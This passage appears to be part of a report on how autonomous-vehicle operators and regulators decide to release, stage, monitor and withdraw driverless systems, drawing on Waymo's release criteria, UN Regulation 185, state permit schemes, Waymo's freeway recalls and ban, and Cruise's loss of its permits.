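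A small chance that the safety case is wrong can matter more than the failure rate it claims. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give an example from aviation. Suppose assessors are 99% confident that a new aircraft has at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of a catastrophic failure per flight. If they are wrong, the chance could be as high as 10⁻³. The most they can promise for the next flight is

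0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Improving the claim from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰ would make almost no difference, whereas halving the doubt would halve the result. The worst case becomes less believable with every safe flight, but slowly. For a system with 80% confidence in a limit of 10⁻⁵, it takes about 1,000 missions without an accident before assessors can believe even 10⁻⁴.

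### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* claims that no autonomous vehicle company had previously disclosed as much about how it decides on a release. The company reviews twelve criteria before it deploys safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle:

| Criterion | What Waymo checks | Public numbers |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have found the ways the system could fail, fall short or invite misuse, and reduced each risk to its target | None |
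| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in and how much harm could follow | None |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and how risky the gaps are | None |
| Collision avoidance | How the software handles emergencies that other road users start | The reference driver, but not the current passing scores |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers | Human crash rates, but not the required margin |
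| Impeded progress | How often and how long cars stop improperly, drive too slowly or need someone to retrieve them | None |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and the rate of violations in traffic | None |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, across all the other criteria | Injury crashes after release, but no target |
| High severity | Whether tests cover situations that could seriously injure someone, and how often new ones turn up | None |
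| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each bug, and whether engineers have dealt with it | None |
| Risk management | Whether any risk above "very low" has had a review and met its deadline | A label without a figure |
| Field safety | Whether staff detect new dangers in service and can suspend operations | None |

Some of these criteria measure how the car drives, and others measure whether people have finished their work. The car could avoid crashes very well in simulation and still fail the review because nobody had checked a braking requirement. The criterion for impeded progress sets separate targets for stops near fast roads, delays to other traffic and cars that someone has to retrieve.

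The high-severity criterion also includes an estimate of what the tests have missed. Many kinds of dangerous situation probably remain undiscovered if engineers keep finding new ones at the same rate, and fewer if new ones have become rare despite a thorough search.

The published criteria contain no pass marks. In one place, Favarò and colleagues print "X%" where a threshold would go. They argue that industry and regulators should agree on the metrics before they agree on minimum values. That order is sensible for an industry standard, but Waymo could still publish the values it already uses. Without them, an outsider can see that Waymo's criteria are good but can't tell what results the company requires. Its crash statistics partly fill this gap, but they are available only after the cars have been on the road.

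### Who signs, and what happens when a criterion fails

An expert owns each criterion and writes a report on the proposed release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the final decision. It also approves the targets before each review begins, so managers can't quietly lower one after seeing a bad result.

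A failed criterion doesn't automatically stop a release. Favarò and colleagues explain that no criterion outranks the others and that a single bad indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked entire deployments and restricted services already running. New criteria start as background information and count formally only once they have proved useful.

The board can delay the release until engineers fix the problem, as *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes. It can also exclude a condition such as dense fog from the operating domain, or send the software to a few cars first and check whether they perform as predicted in the review. Another option is to limit the fleet's total mileage, or to allow more miles in a city where the cars have driven a lot and fewer in one where heavy rain is common.

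A mileage limit is a good response to uncertainty but a poor one to a known defect. If the board expects one serious crash per ten million miles, limiting the fleet to two million miles reduces the expected number of crashes to 0.2, but a cyclist next to one of the cars is in just as much danger as before. If the software sometimes runs red lights, the board should have it fixed or keep the cars away from traffic lights.

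Waymo is right to combine the criteria, because a rigid rule could block a good release over a statistical fluke. But weighing them together lets a strong crash record offset a dangerous pattern of driving, which Koopman and Widen would forbid. A few kinds of failure, such as repeatedly passing stopped school buses, should block a release regardless of the other results.

### How Aurora and Tesla removed their supervisors

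Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, once it considered its safety case for that route complete. It had already published the structure of the case, which rests on five main claims. The truck must drive proficiently, remain safe when something breaks, and cope with misuse and unavoidable events. The company must also keep improving the system and be trustworthy.

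In the months before the launch, the company had told investors what percentage of the work on its safety case was finished. Investors could follow this easily, but a completion figure encourages people to close open questions. The percentage should fall when a team discovers a new hazard, and few managers want to report that shortly before a launch.

Within weeks, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat as an observer. Paccar, which made the truck, had asked for this because the truck contained some prototype parts. Aurora maintained that the truck could operate safely without the observer. The episode shows that a supplier can also influence a release, and that an operator can return to an earlier stage without waiting for a crash.

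Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee supervising from the front passenger seat of each car. In January 2026, it began carrying passengers in a few cars without a supervisor, while other cars kept theirs. Removing supervisors from only some cars is a reasonable way to limit the damage from a mistake. However, Tesla had published neither a safety case nor a list of release criteria comparable to Waymo's, so the public couldn't tell why the company had decided the supervisors were no longer necessary.

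Waymo, Aurora and Tesla each started with a few vehicles in a limited area. They differ in how much an outsider can check. Waymo has published the questions it used to decide and many of its results. Aurora has published the structure of its safety argument, and Tesla has mainly announced that it decided to release.

### The UN procedure

On 24 June 2026, UN members adopted the same technical requirements for automated driving under two treaties. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, provides no such recognition.

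Regulation 185 is not in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The treaty has 62 members, so 13 objections would block adoption.

Under Regulation 185, an approval authority examines a manufacturer in four ways:

1. **It audits the safety management system.** This is the set of procedures and responsibilities by which the company finds and controls hazards, from the first design until the last vehicle leaves service.
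2. **It assesses the tests.** The manufacturer uses simulation, test tracks and public roads, and has to show that each is a credible source of evidence for the claim it supports. The authority can demand a demonstration or further tests.
3. **It reviews the safety case.** The manufacturer must define the operating domain, including roads, speeds, weather and lighting, and show that any residual risk there is not unreasonable.
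4. **It follows the vehicles after release.** The manufacturer has to monitor them, investigate incidents and report the important ones. The vehicles must also record safety-related data.

The rules contain requirements for driving, but most are general. For example, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Sidley found no numerical performance limits in the draft and no requirement to use a particular technology.

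Regulators have good reasons to avoid fixed limits. UN Regulation 157 could specify how a car must respond when another cuts in, because it covers automated lane keeping and little else, but the new rules have to work for both a robotaxi in Tokyo and a truck on a Swedish motorway. A short list of tests would leave out most of what these vehicles encounter, and manufacturers could tune their software to pass those tests.

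A drawback of this flexibility is that two competent authorities could disagree about the same safety case, with no numerical threshold to settle the matter. Mutual recognition makes this more serious, because a manufacturer could apply to the most lenient authority and then sell its vehicles in other member countries. According to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to those that receive an approval from abroad, and Britain replied that they applied only to the authority that grants it. Other countries may therefore never review a weak assessment.

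Guidance sent to the UN forum in November 2026 should make authorities more consistent, although it adds no obligations. The European Commission has proposed amendments, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that would harmonise the audits and require an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, such as an outage that leaves hundreds of robotaxis blocking city streets.

Definitions still matter in rules with so few numbers, because a manufacturer whose safety case promises to protect "other road users" needs to know what that term covers. In May 2026, an organisation called Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and that they postponed the question.

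### Permits, self-certification and authorisation

The UN rules won't automatically change American law. Under the 1998 agreement, each country is expected to start its own process for adopting them, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country that can't do so must give its reasons in writing. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text. American law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and a standard that relies on officials to judge an argument doesn't meet either requirement.

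Under federal law, manufacturers still certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard specifies how well an automated system must drive. NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance in July 2026, with comments open for a year, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand the agency's powers and replace the states' separate rules with a federal framework.

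California fills some of this gap with permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers and charge them, so it may have to wait for two state agencies even after it meets its own standards.

In 2025, the department proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles for cars at each testing stage, and 500,000 for heavy trucks. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a serious crash would show only that the serious crash rate is below 60 per million miles. Human drivers have about 0.2 serious crashes per million miles in the areas where Waymo operates. Such a minimum can keep out companies that have barely tested their vehicles, but officials would be wrong to treat meeting it as evidence of safety.

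Texas had no comparable permit when Aurora and Tesla removed their supervisors there. Under a law passed in 2025, it has since introduced an authorisation that relies largely on the companies' own statements.

Great Britain is building a scheme with more steps than either state's. A vehicle first needs type approval, and officials will check it against the UN rules. It then needs authorisation from the transport secretary under the law's "self-driving test", which requires that it be designed to travel autonomously and able to do so safely and legally. After authorisation, a regulator monitors the vehicle, and the transport secretary must assess the whole self-driving fleet every year. When the government published its draft safety principles in June 2026, it had not yet consulted on the details of authorisation, according to *Automated vehicles*. The principles don't cover the moment when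 a vehicle hands control back to a person, which the government intends to regulate separately.

British law has a separate permit for driverless passenger services. The government planned to use it for pilots from spring 2026, before the full scheme is ready. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, so cities in Britain can refuse a robotaxi service, a power San Francisco lacks.

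The British scheme should catch more mistakes before release than American self-certification does, because an official has to approve the release. It also delays vehicles that may be safer than the drivers they replace. California's permits are a good compromise as long as the agencies decide each step on the evidence rather than on whether the company has completed the required miles.

Shipping regulators are introducing the rules themselves in stages. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, scheduled a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships for adoption in May 2026. Governments are meant to gain experience with it before a mandatory code takes effect in 2032. Like the UN's road rules, the voluntary code mostly sets goals, and shipowners have to define the conditions in which a ship can operate and assess the risks. Every ship must have a human master who is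 responsible for it but may be ashore, a requirement with no equivalent on the road.

### How large the next stage can be

Suppose a robotaxi fleet has driven one million miles without a serious crash. By the rule of three, its true rate is at most about three per million miles, with 95% confidence. If the next stage is 100,000 miles long, the expected number of serious crashes is at most

(3 ÷ 1,000,000) × 100,000 = 0.3

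At that rate, the chance of at least one serious crash during the stage would be 26% (1 − e^(−0.3)). Human drivers would average about 0.02 serious crashes over the same distance, so the record so far shows only that the fleet is no more than 14 times as dangerous as human drivers. Keeping the stage short limits how many people could be hurt if the safety case is badly wrong.

An operator that accepts 0.3 expected crashes per stage can make each stage a tenth as long as all the miles driven so far. For a fleet that has driven 1 million miles, the first three stages are 100,000, 110,000 and 121,000 miles. If there are no crashes, the fleet passes 14 million total miles after 28 stages, and the upper limit on its crash rate then equals the human rate. At one stage a week, this takes a little over six months.

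If a fleet really had three serious crashes per million miles, the operator would almost certainly find out during the staged release. After eight stages, the fleet would have driven another 1.1 million miles, with a 97% chance of at least one serious crash. But people would have been hurt by then, so the operator needs good reasons for confidence before the first stage.

### Building on past safe operation

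Bishop and colleagues show how to include those reasons. They work out the probability of getting through the next stage without a mishap from the distance already driven and how confident the assessors were beforehand. In the simplest version, the assessors state only the probability that the system has no dangerous design faults, and the method assumes the worst about everything else.

For the fleet with one million safe miles, the calculation works like this:

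1. Before the first mile, the assessors give the system a 50% chance of being free of dangerous faults.
2. If it does have a fault, the worst kind for the next stage is one that causes about 1.25 serious crashes per million miles. A more dangerous fault would probably have shown up already, and a milder one would be less likely to cause a crash in the next 100,000 miles.
3. A fleet with this fault has a 29% chance of driving one million miles without a serious crash.
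4. The clean record therefore reduces the probability of a fault from 50% to 0.29 ÷ (1 + 0.29) = 22%.
5. With the fault, the chance of a serious crash in the next 100,000 miles is 12%.
6. The overall chance is 0.22 × 0.12, or about 2.6%.

This is a tenth of the 26% from the simpler method, and the difference comes from the assessors' initial confidence. If they can't justify the 50%, they can't use the result. Bishop and colleagues calculate how much initial confidence an operator needs, depending on how long the next stage is compared with all the previous ones:

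| Next stage compared with past operation | For a 90% chance of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as long | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equally long | 67% | 82% | 94% |
| Five times as long | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| Ten times as long | 86% | 93% | 99% |

Short stages let the operator start with modest confidence and gain more as the system operates safely. The past record adds little when the next stage is much longer than all the earlier ones combined. To be 99% sure of getting through a stage ten times as long as everything before it, the assessors must already have been 99% sure at the beginning.

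A growing fleet reaches the mileage limit of its next stage sooner than a fleet of constant size. Suppose the record supports a next stage with five times the mileage driven so far. After one safe year, a fleet of constant size can continue for another five. If a factory instead builds up the fleet from zero by adding the same number of cars every month, total mileage grows with the square of time. Reaching six times the original mileage then takes only √6, or about 2.45, times as long, so one safe year supports about 1.45 more years.

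Faster production shortens the period further. In one example, a fleet has grown steadily for five years, and its operator can expect another 7.2 years without a mishap. If the manufacturer suddenly quadruples production, this falls to 4.5 years, because the additional cars cover the same future mileage sooner. Bishop and colleagues suggest increasing production in steps, so that the operator always has time to learn from the cars already on the road.

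### When safe miles stop counting

The method assumes that the chance of a mishap stays the same from one trip to the next. This is reasonable for an automated crane or a driverless metro train that does the same job for years with the same software. If a fleet of these machines needs to work for 30 years, five years without a mishap can support operating it for the remaining 25, given 92% initial confidence that it has no dangerous faults.

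Robotaxis break the assumption more often, because their software keeps changing. Safe driving in summer is also weak evidence of safety in winter, and a pilot in one district can't represent a whole city. Bishop and colleagues would still count miles driven before a change if the developer could convincingly show that the change had not made the vehicle less safe. The developer has to show this in the safety case, because those miles aren't evidence of the change's effect.

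It is also hard to believe that a car driven by neural networks has no dangerous faults. For the first months of testing, assessors can instead claim that accidents are extremely rare. In one example, they are 80% confident that the car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. They can then allow each stage to include up to three times as much driving as all previous stages combined, with a 90% chance of no accident. One test car in the first month could become three in the second and nine in the third. As the fleet grows, though, even very rare accidents become likely, and the claim is no longer a good approximation of having no dangerous faults.

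A single accident destroys the confidence the method has built up. Bishop and colleagues find this appropriate in a pilot, because an accident after 100,000 kilometres would be alarming in a car that should have fewer than one per 100 million kilometres. It makes no sense for a large fleet, which will have accidents even if it is very safe. By then, the operator should use ordinary crash statistics. The method doesn't yet cover the period in between, when a fleet has had one or two accidents and nobody can tell whether it was unlucky or is dangerous.

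Koopman rejects staging based on mileage alone. In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), he argues that this approach exposes other road users to undue risk, even when developers believe the system is probably perfect. He sees the same problem in the gradual release of software updates. He would build confidence in the safety case instead of in the vehicle's accident-free miles.

His objection is strongest in the earliest stages, when a clean record proves little and the people on the street haven't agreed to take part in a test. It isn't a reason to avoid small stages, because a larger first release would expose more people to the same unknown fault. An operator can combine the two approaches by using mileage to limit the size of the next stage and the safety case to decide whether to proceed to it. If the hospital shuttle's first month reveals three kinds of hazard missing from its safety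 case, the operator should stop expanding the service, even if nobody has been hurt.

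## Monitoring after release and withdrawing permission

An operator that reacts only to injuries will learn about most new hazards too late. Waymo's cars had three confirmed serious crashes in 271 million miles, so a new fault could spread through the fleet and stay there for months without changing that count. Operators therefore also track less serious, much more common events.

Near misses, such as sudden hard braking, can reveal that a car misjudges distances, but not that it fails to detect some objects. Traffic violations are easier to define, because a car either stopped for the red light or didn't. Police tickets cover only the violations that an officer or a camera caught, but a company can search the recordings of its whole fleet.

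Requests for help show which situations the software can't resolve on its own. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stood still for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times in one day, and workers had to clear about 60 of them off the road. These figures come from GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. Few of those stops would appear in a list of crashes. However, requests for help also miss some problems, because a car that doesn't recognise roadworks can drive into them without contacting a remote agent.

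Every count of failures should be divided by the number of times the failure could have occurred. Ten illegally passed school buses in a month are alarming if the fleet met 1,000 stopped buses, but much less so if it met 100,000. Miles driven are a poor substitute, because a fleet can double its mileage in the summer holidays without meeting any school buses.

### What companies must report

In the United States, the main source of public data is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which applies to the manufacturers and operators that the agency has named. They must report a crash if the automation was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. They have five days if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person. The five-day deadline also applies to driverless crashes in which a vehicle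 was towed away. For less serious driverless crashes, they have until the middle of the following month. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

The definition of a crash is broad. If a robotaxi swerves and makes a cyclist hit a parked car, its operator has to report the crash even though the robotaxi touched nothing. The operator must also report an alleged crash before checking whether the allegation is true. A report can quickly lead to an investigation. On 28 January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of the Waymo that struck a child in Santa Monica, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) gives a report under this order as the reason.

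NHTSA's order does not require companies to report near misses, such as a robotaxi driving past a road crew at high speed without hitting anything. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA rejected proposals to add near misses because companies would have more to report and the agency wanted to concentrate on the reports that had been most useful in investigations. It still learns about some near misses from complaints, the news and the safety defect reports that manufacturers must file separately. In July 2026 it warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency services, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

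The agency has a point about near misses in general, since companies would disagree about what counts as one. But driving into a closed lane or past a stopped school bus is easy to define. Requiring reports of a short list of such events would be a small burden on companies, and NHTSA could add the list when it turns the order into a permanent regulation, as it plans to do.

The UN rules are broader and less exact. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to report critical incidents, such as collisions and potential safety gaps, to the approval authority. The new Regulation 185 also requires reports of important incidents. A manufacturer may have to report a hazard before it causes a crash, but it has more discretion to decide that an incident wasn't important.

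### What an update does to old evidence

Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles when, on 20 August 2025, the company released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the update, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo deployed the software widely in mid-September, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September.

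The feature that caused the violations hadn't changed, so engineers who retested only the new prediction software could easily have missed the problem. Years of safe driving with the earlier versions couldn't have revealed it either.

Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a certain kind of failure. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03 failures per million miles. The company then installs new software and drives another four million miles without a failure. The limit barely changes if the old miles still count in full, but it rises to 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 per million, 25 times as high, if they don't count at all. An assessor who treats ten old miles as worth one new mile gets 3 ÷ (10 + 4), or about 0.21.

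How much an operator should discount its old evidence depends on what changed, and no formula gives the right amount. Correcting the map of one street should leave nearly all of that evidence valid, but new prediction software affects almost everything the car does.

A gradual rollout limits the harm from a faulty update while the company collects evidence. If an update causes one dangerous mistake per 100,000 miles, and the company installs it on 5% of a fleet that drives four million miles a week, it can expect two such mistakes in the first week, with an 86% chance of at least one. If it installed the update on the whole fleet, it could expect 40. But a trial can reveal a fault only if it includes the situation in which the fault arises. A trial in July would have given Waymo almost no evidence about how its cars handle school buses, because most schools are closed then.

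### Waymo's year on the freeway

Waymo began carrying the public on freeways without a driver in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reported that Pierre Kreitmann, one of Waymo's engineering directors, pointed out at the time that crashes are more severe at freeway speeds. Roadworks and police operations can also differ on freeways, and both caused trouble for Waymo within a year.

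The first incidents listed in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) were in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until staff had improved how the fleet responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Some failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

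Waymo owns the cars, so it carried out the recall itself by installing new software. The update was meant to help the cars recognise roadworks, give roadworks more weight against other hazards and slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its advance information on planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. It began installing the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to July.

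The entries resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

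On 6 November, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating domain to keep them away from closed lanes. Three more cars entered a coned-off construction zone on 9 November, and the company added restrictions over the next two days, according to the recall documents cited in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The same day, Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that testing continued with people behind the wheel. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of all 4,488 vehicles in its driverless fleet. It had no permanent remedy yet, so its interim remedy was to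 keep the vehicles off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn entries.

The obvious weakness of the 6 November restriction was that it required the company to know which lanes were closed, and road crews change the closures from night to night. A complete freeway ban is much easier to carry out because freeway locations are fixed. Waymo had already had a similar problem with floods. By 20 April 2026, it had updated its maps and tightened its weather limits as an interim remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). In May, it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

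### Why few crashes did not prevent the ban

Waymo responded to the ban by saying that nobody had been hurt and that the episodes were "largely isolated incidents". Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that the company has cited its low rate of serious crashes in earlier disputes. Waymo told Engadget that the November recalls were "standard steps" in improving its technology (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

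Waymo's comparison of its crash record with that of human drivers leaves out freeways, so it can't show that the cars are safe there. Eleven entries without a collision are also weak evidence, because even if one entry in ten led to a collision, there would be a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) of getting through 11 without one.

A rough calculation shows how much risk could build up before the first crash. Suppose a tenth of Waymo's four million weekly miles were on freeways. In the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, the fleet would have driven about 2.3 million freeway miles, with 4.8 entries per million. If one entry in 500 killed a road worker, this hazard alone would cause

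4.8 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 500 ≈ 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile

or about one per 100 million miles. That is close to the rate for American drivers from all causes together. Both assumptions are invented, and the real risk could be much lower. But a fleet could run at this level of risk for years before a death revealed it.

The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering places where people were at work. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions. One entry can be bad luck, but a series that continues after a recall suggests that the company doesn't yet understand the cause. The cars also endangered road workers, who gain nothing from the ride, and Koopman and Widen's criteria would forbid such a transfer of risk even if average safety improved.

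The best argument against the ban is that it could lead to more deaths if Waymo's cars are much safer on freeways than human drivers, because passengers would go back to human-driven taxis. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said the data still show that autonomous vehicles are safer than people, but that the vehicles often can't understand context. He is quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), where Koopman calls the ban a tougher response than before and "a good thing". He expects the loss of airport trips to hurt Waymo most.

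The DMV was right, mainly because its ban was narrow. Waymo lost permission only where the problem had arisen and could keep driving in cities, where its record is good. A regulator that grants permission in small pieces can take back one piece without shutting down the whole service. California's April 2026 rules also allow much smaller withdrawals. According to Sierra Daily News, local emergency officials can declare a temporary no-go zone, and any driverless car already inside it has to leave. At the federal level, NHTSA's July 2026 exemption for Zoox lets the agency expand the company's permissions as its technology matures, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

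### Judging whether a remedy worked

Waymo noticed in October 2025 that its cars were passing more school buses, and its engineers found the cause. On 30 October, the company decided to send out a fix before the next regular release, and it updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The Safety Board then considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and decided on a recall anyway. By then, Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions.

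On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software fix had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said every car had the new software, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

A remedy can do what its maker promised and still leave the danger in place. Waymo's update stopped cars from driving on when their software classified them as blocking the school bus. It couldn't prevent the January 2026 incident in Austin, in which a remote agent wrongly told a car that there was no school bus with active signals. Because a child crossing the road is in danger whatever the cause, NHTSA should judge the remedy by how often cars still pass stopped buses.

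Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is fairly good evidence that something changed. The 12 citations fell within 51 days, or about seven a month. At that rate, the chance of a school month without one is about one in 1,000. But schools close for the summer, and the number of citations depends on who is watching for violations. The lack of citations since March also doesn't show that the November 2025 remedy was adequate, because later updates may explain it.

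A better test would compare the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed before and after the update. Waymo can calculate this from its recordings, and NHTSA could check the result against violations recorded by schools, such as the 19 that Austin's school district documented.

### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost its permission partly because it failed to fully inform officials about a crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

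The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It called the cars unsafe for public operation and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials a video of the first impact but hadn't disclosed the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. Employees who knew about the dragging didn't mention it because they expected the video to show it. Cruise's first reports under the federal crash-reporting order also left out the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. General Motors stopped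 funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The dragging was a serious driving failure and could have justified a suspension by itself. The omission made it harder to limit the suspension to that one fault. Officials depend on the operator for most of what they know about a fleet, so if it leaves out the worst part of one crash, they have to wonder what is missing from its other reports. A software update can't remove that doubt. Operators should state the worst known fact first, in words, and correct an incomplete report before somebody else does.

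### A stopping rule

Before releasing an autonomous system, an operator should decide how many incidents will make it withdraw the system from use. If managers choose the number after release, they will find reasons to treat the latest incident as an exception.

If a fleet normally averages two incidents of one kind a month, such as entering a closed lane, and they happen independently, the probability of exactly k incidents in a month is e⁻² × 2ᵏ ÷ k!. Adding this up for zero to five incidents gives 98.3%. Six or more therefore happen by chance in only 1.7% of months, so six looks like a sensible trigger.

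Now suppose a bad update triples the true rate to six a month. The same trigger fires in only 55% of months. There is a 20% chance that it stays silent for two months in a row, and the fleet could have as many as ten incidents in that time. Other triggers trade one kind of mistake for the other:

| Incidents that stop the fleet | False alarm in a given month | At least one false alarm in a year | Fires in a given month if the rate has tripled |
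|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 84% | 85% |
| 5 | 5% | 48% | 71% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 18% | 55% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 26% |

Counting incidents over a longer period shows more reliably whether the total reflects the quality of the driving or chance. A trigger of 12 incidents in three months gives a false alarm in 2% of quarters and catches a tripled rate 95% of the time. But if the operator checks the total only at the end of the quarter, a fleet whose rate has tripled will already have had about 18 incidents.

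When a false alarm stops the fleet, passengers go back to human drivers, who may be more dangerous. A company that has often stopped unnecessarily will also be tempted to raise the threshold. The operator can limit both problems by making the first response small. For example, engineers might review every recording for a common cause after four incidents. After six, the fleet would leave the part of its operating domain where the incidents occurred. Most false alarms would then lead only to a few days' work for some engineers.

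The trigger has to rise as the fleet grows. If the number of cars doubles and nothing else changes, the expected number of incidents rises to four a month, and six or more will happen by chance in 21% of months. Incidents also come in clusters, which the formula doesn't account for. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on 18 May and three on 5 November. If several cars follow one another into the same badly marked closure, they provide less evidence than the same number of entries in different places, so an operator should count both cars and locations. It should also be able to turn the other cars away once the first has gone in.

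A hazard that a company says it has fixed needs a much stricter rule, because the expected number of events is no longer two a month. If the June update was meant to reduce closed-lane entries to one in ten months, two or more in one month would happen by chance only about once in 200 months. Under that rule, the second entry would have been reason enough for Waymo to leave the freeways, before the ninth, tenth and eleventh occurred.

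### What to require before service resumes

The DMV will lift its ban when Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The agency wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The list is sensible because the car on Interstate 280 was dealing with police, not roadworks, so better cone recognition alone would not have solved the problem.

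Waymo had recently dealt with a related fault. In May 2026, one of its cars stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic, but after other vehicles blocked its view of the officer, it drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, the same day as the incident on Interstate 280, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

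The first few days without an entry after Waymo's return would prove very little. The fleet had 11 entries in 40 days, or one every 3.6 days. If Waymo returned at full scale and nothing had improved, it would still have a 5% chance of going 11 days without an entry. To show with 95% confidence that entries had become ten times rarer, it would need 109 days without one. Returning at a tenth of the old mileage would be much safer, but showing the same improvement would take three years.

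Most of the evidence therefore has to come from tests before the cars return to service. Engineers should first replay every recorded entry with the new software and explain why the June update failed to prevent the later ones. They should then test the cars with supervisors on closures not used in development, including some at night, some with missing cones and some with police directing traffic. They should count an entry whenever a supervisor has to take over to keep a car out. By the rule of three, 3,000 varied closures without an entry would show that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000.

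Someone other than the operator should check this evidence. The DMV will do so in California, but Waymo's pause in Arizona, Florida and Texas is voluntary, and the company could end it earlier. It would do better to apply California's conditions everywhere, since the cars run the same kind of software and road crews in Phoenix are just as exposed. It should then return with a few cars on a few freeways, and stop again at the first entry.

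## How armed forces decide that a system is ready

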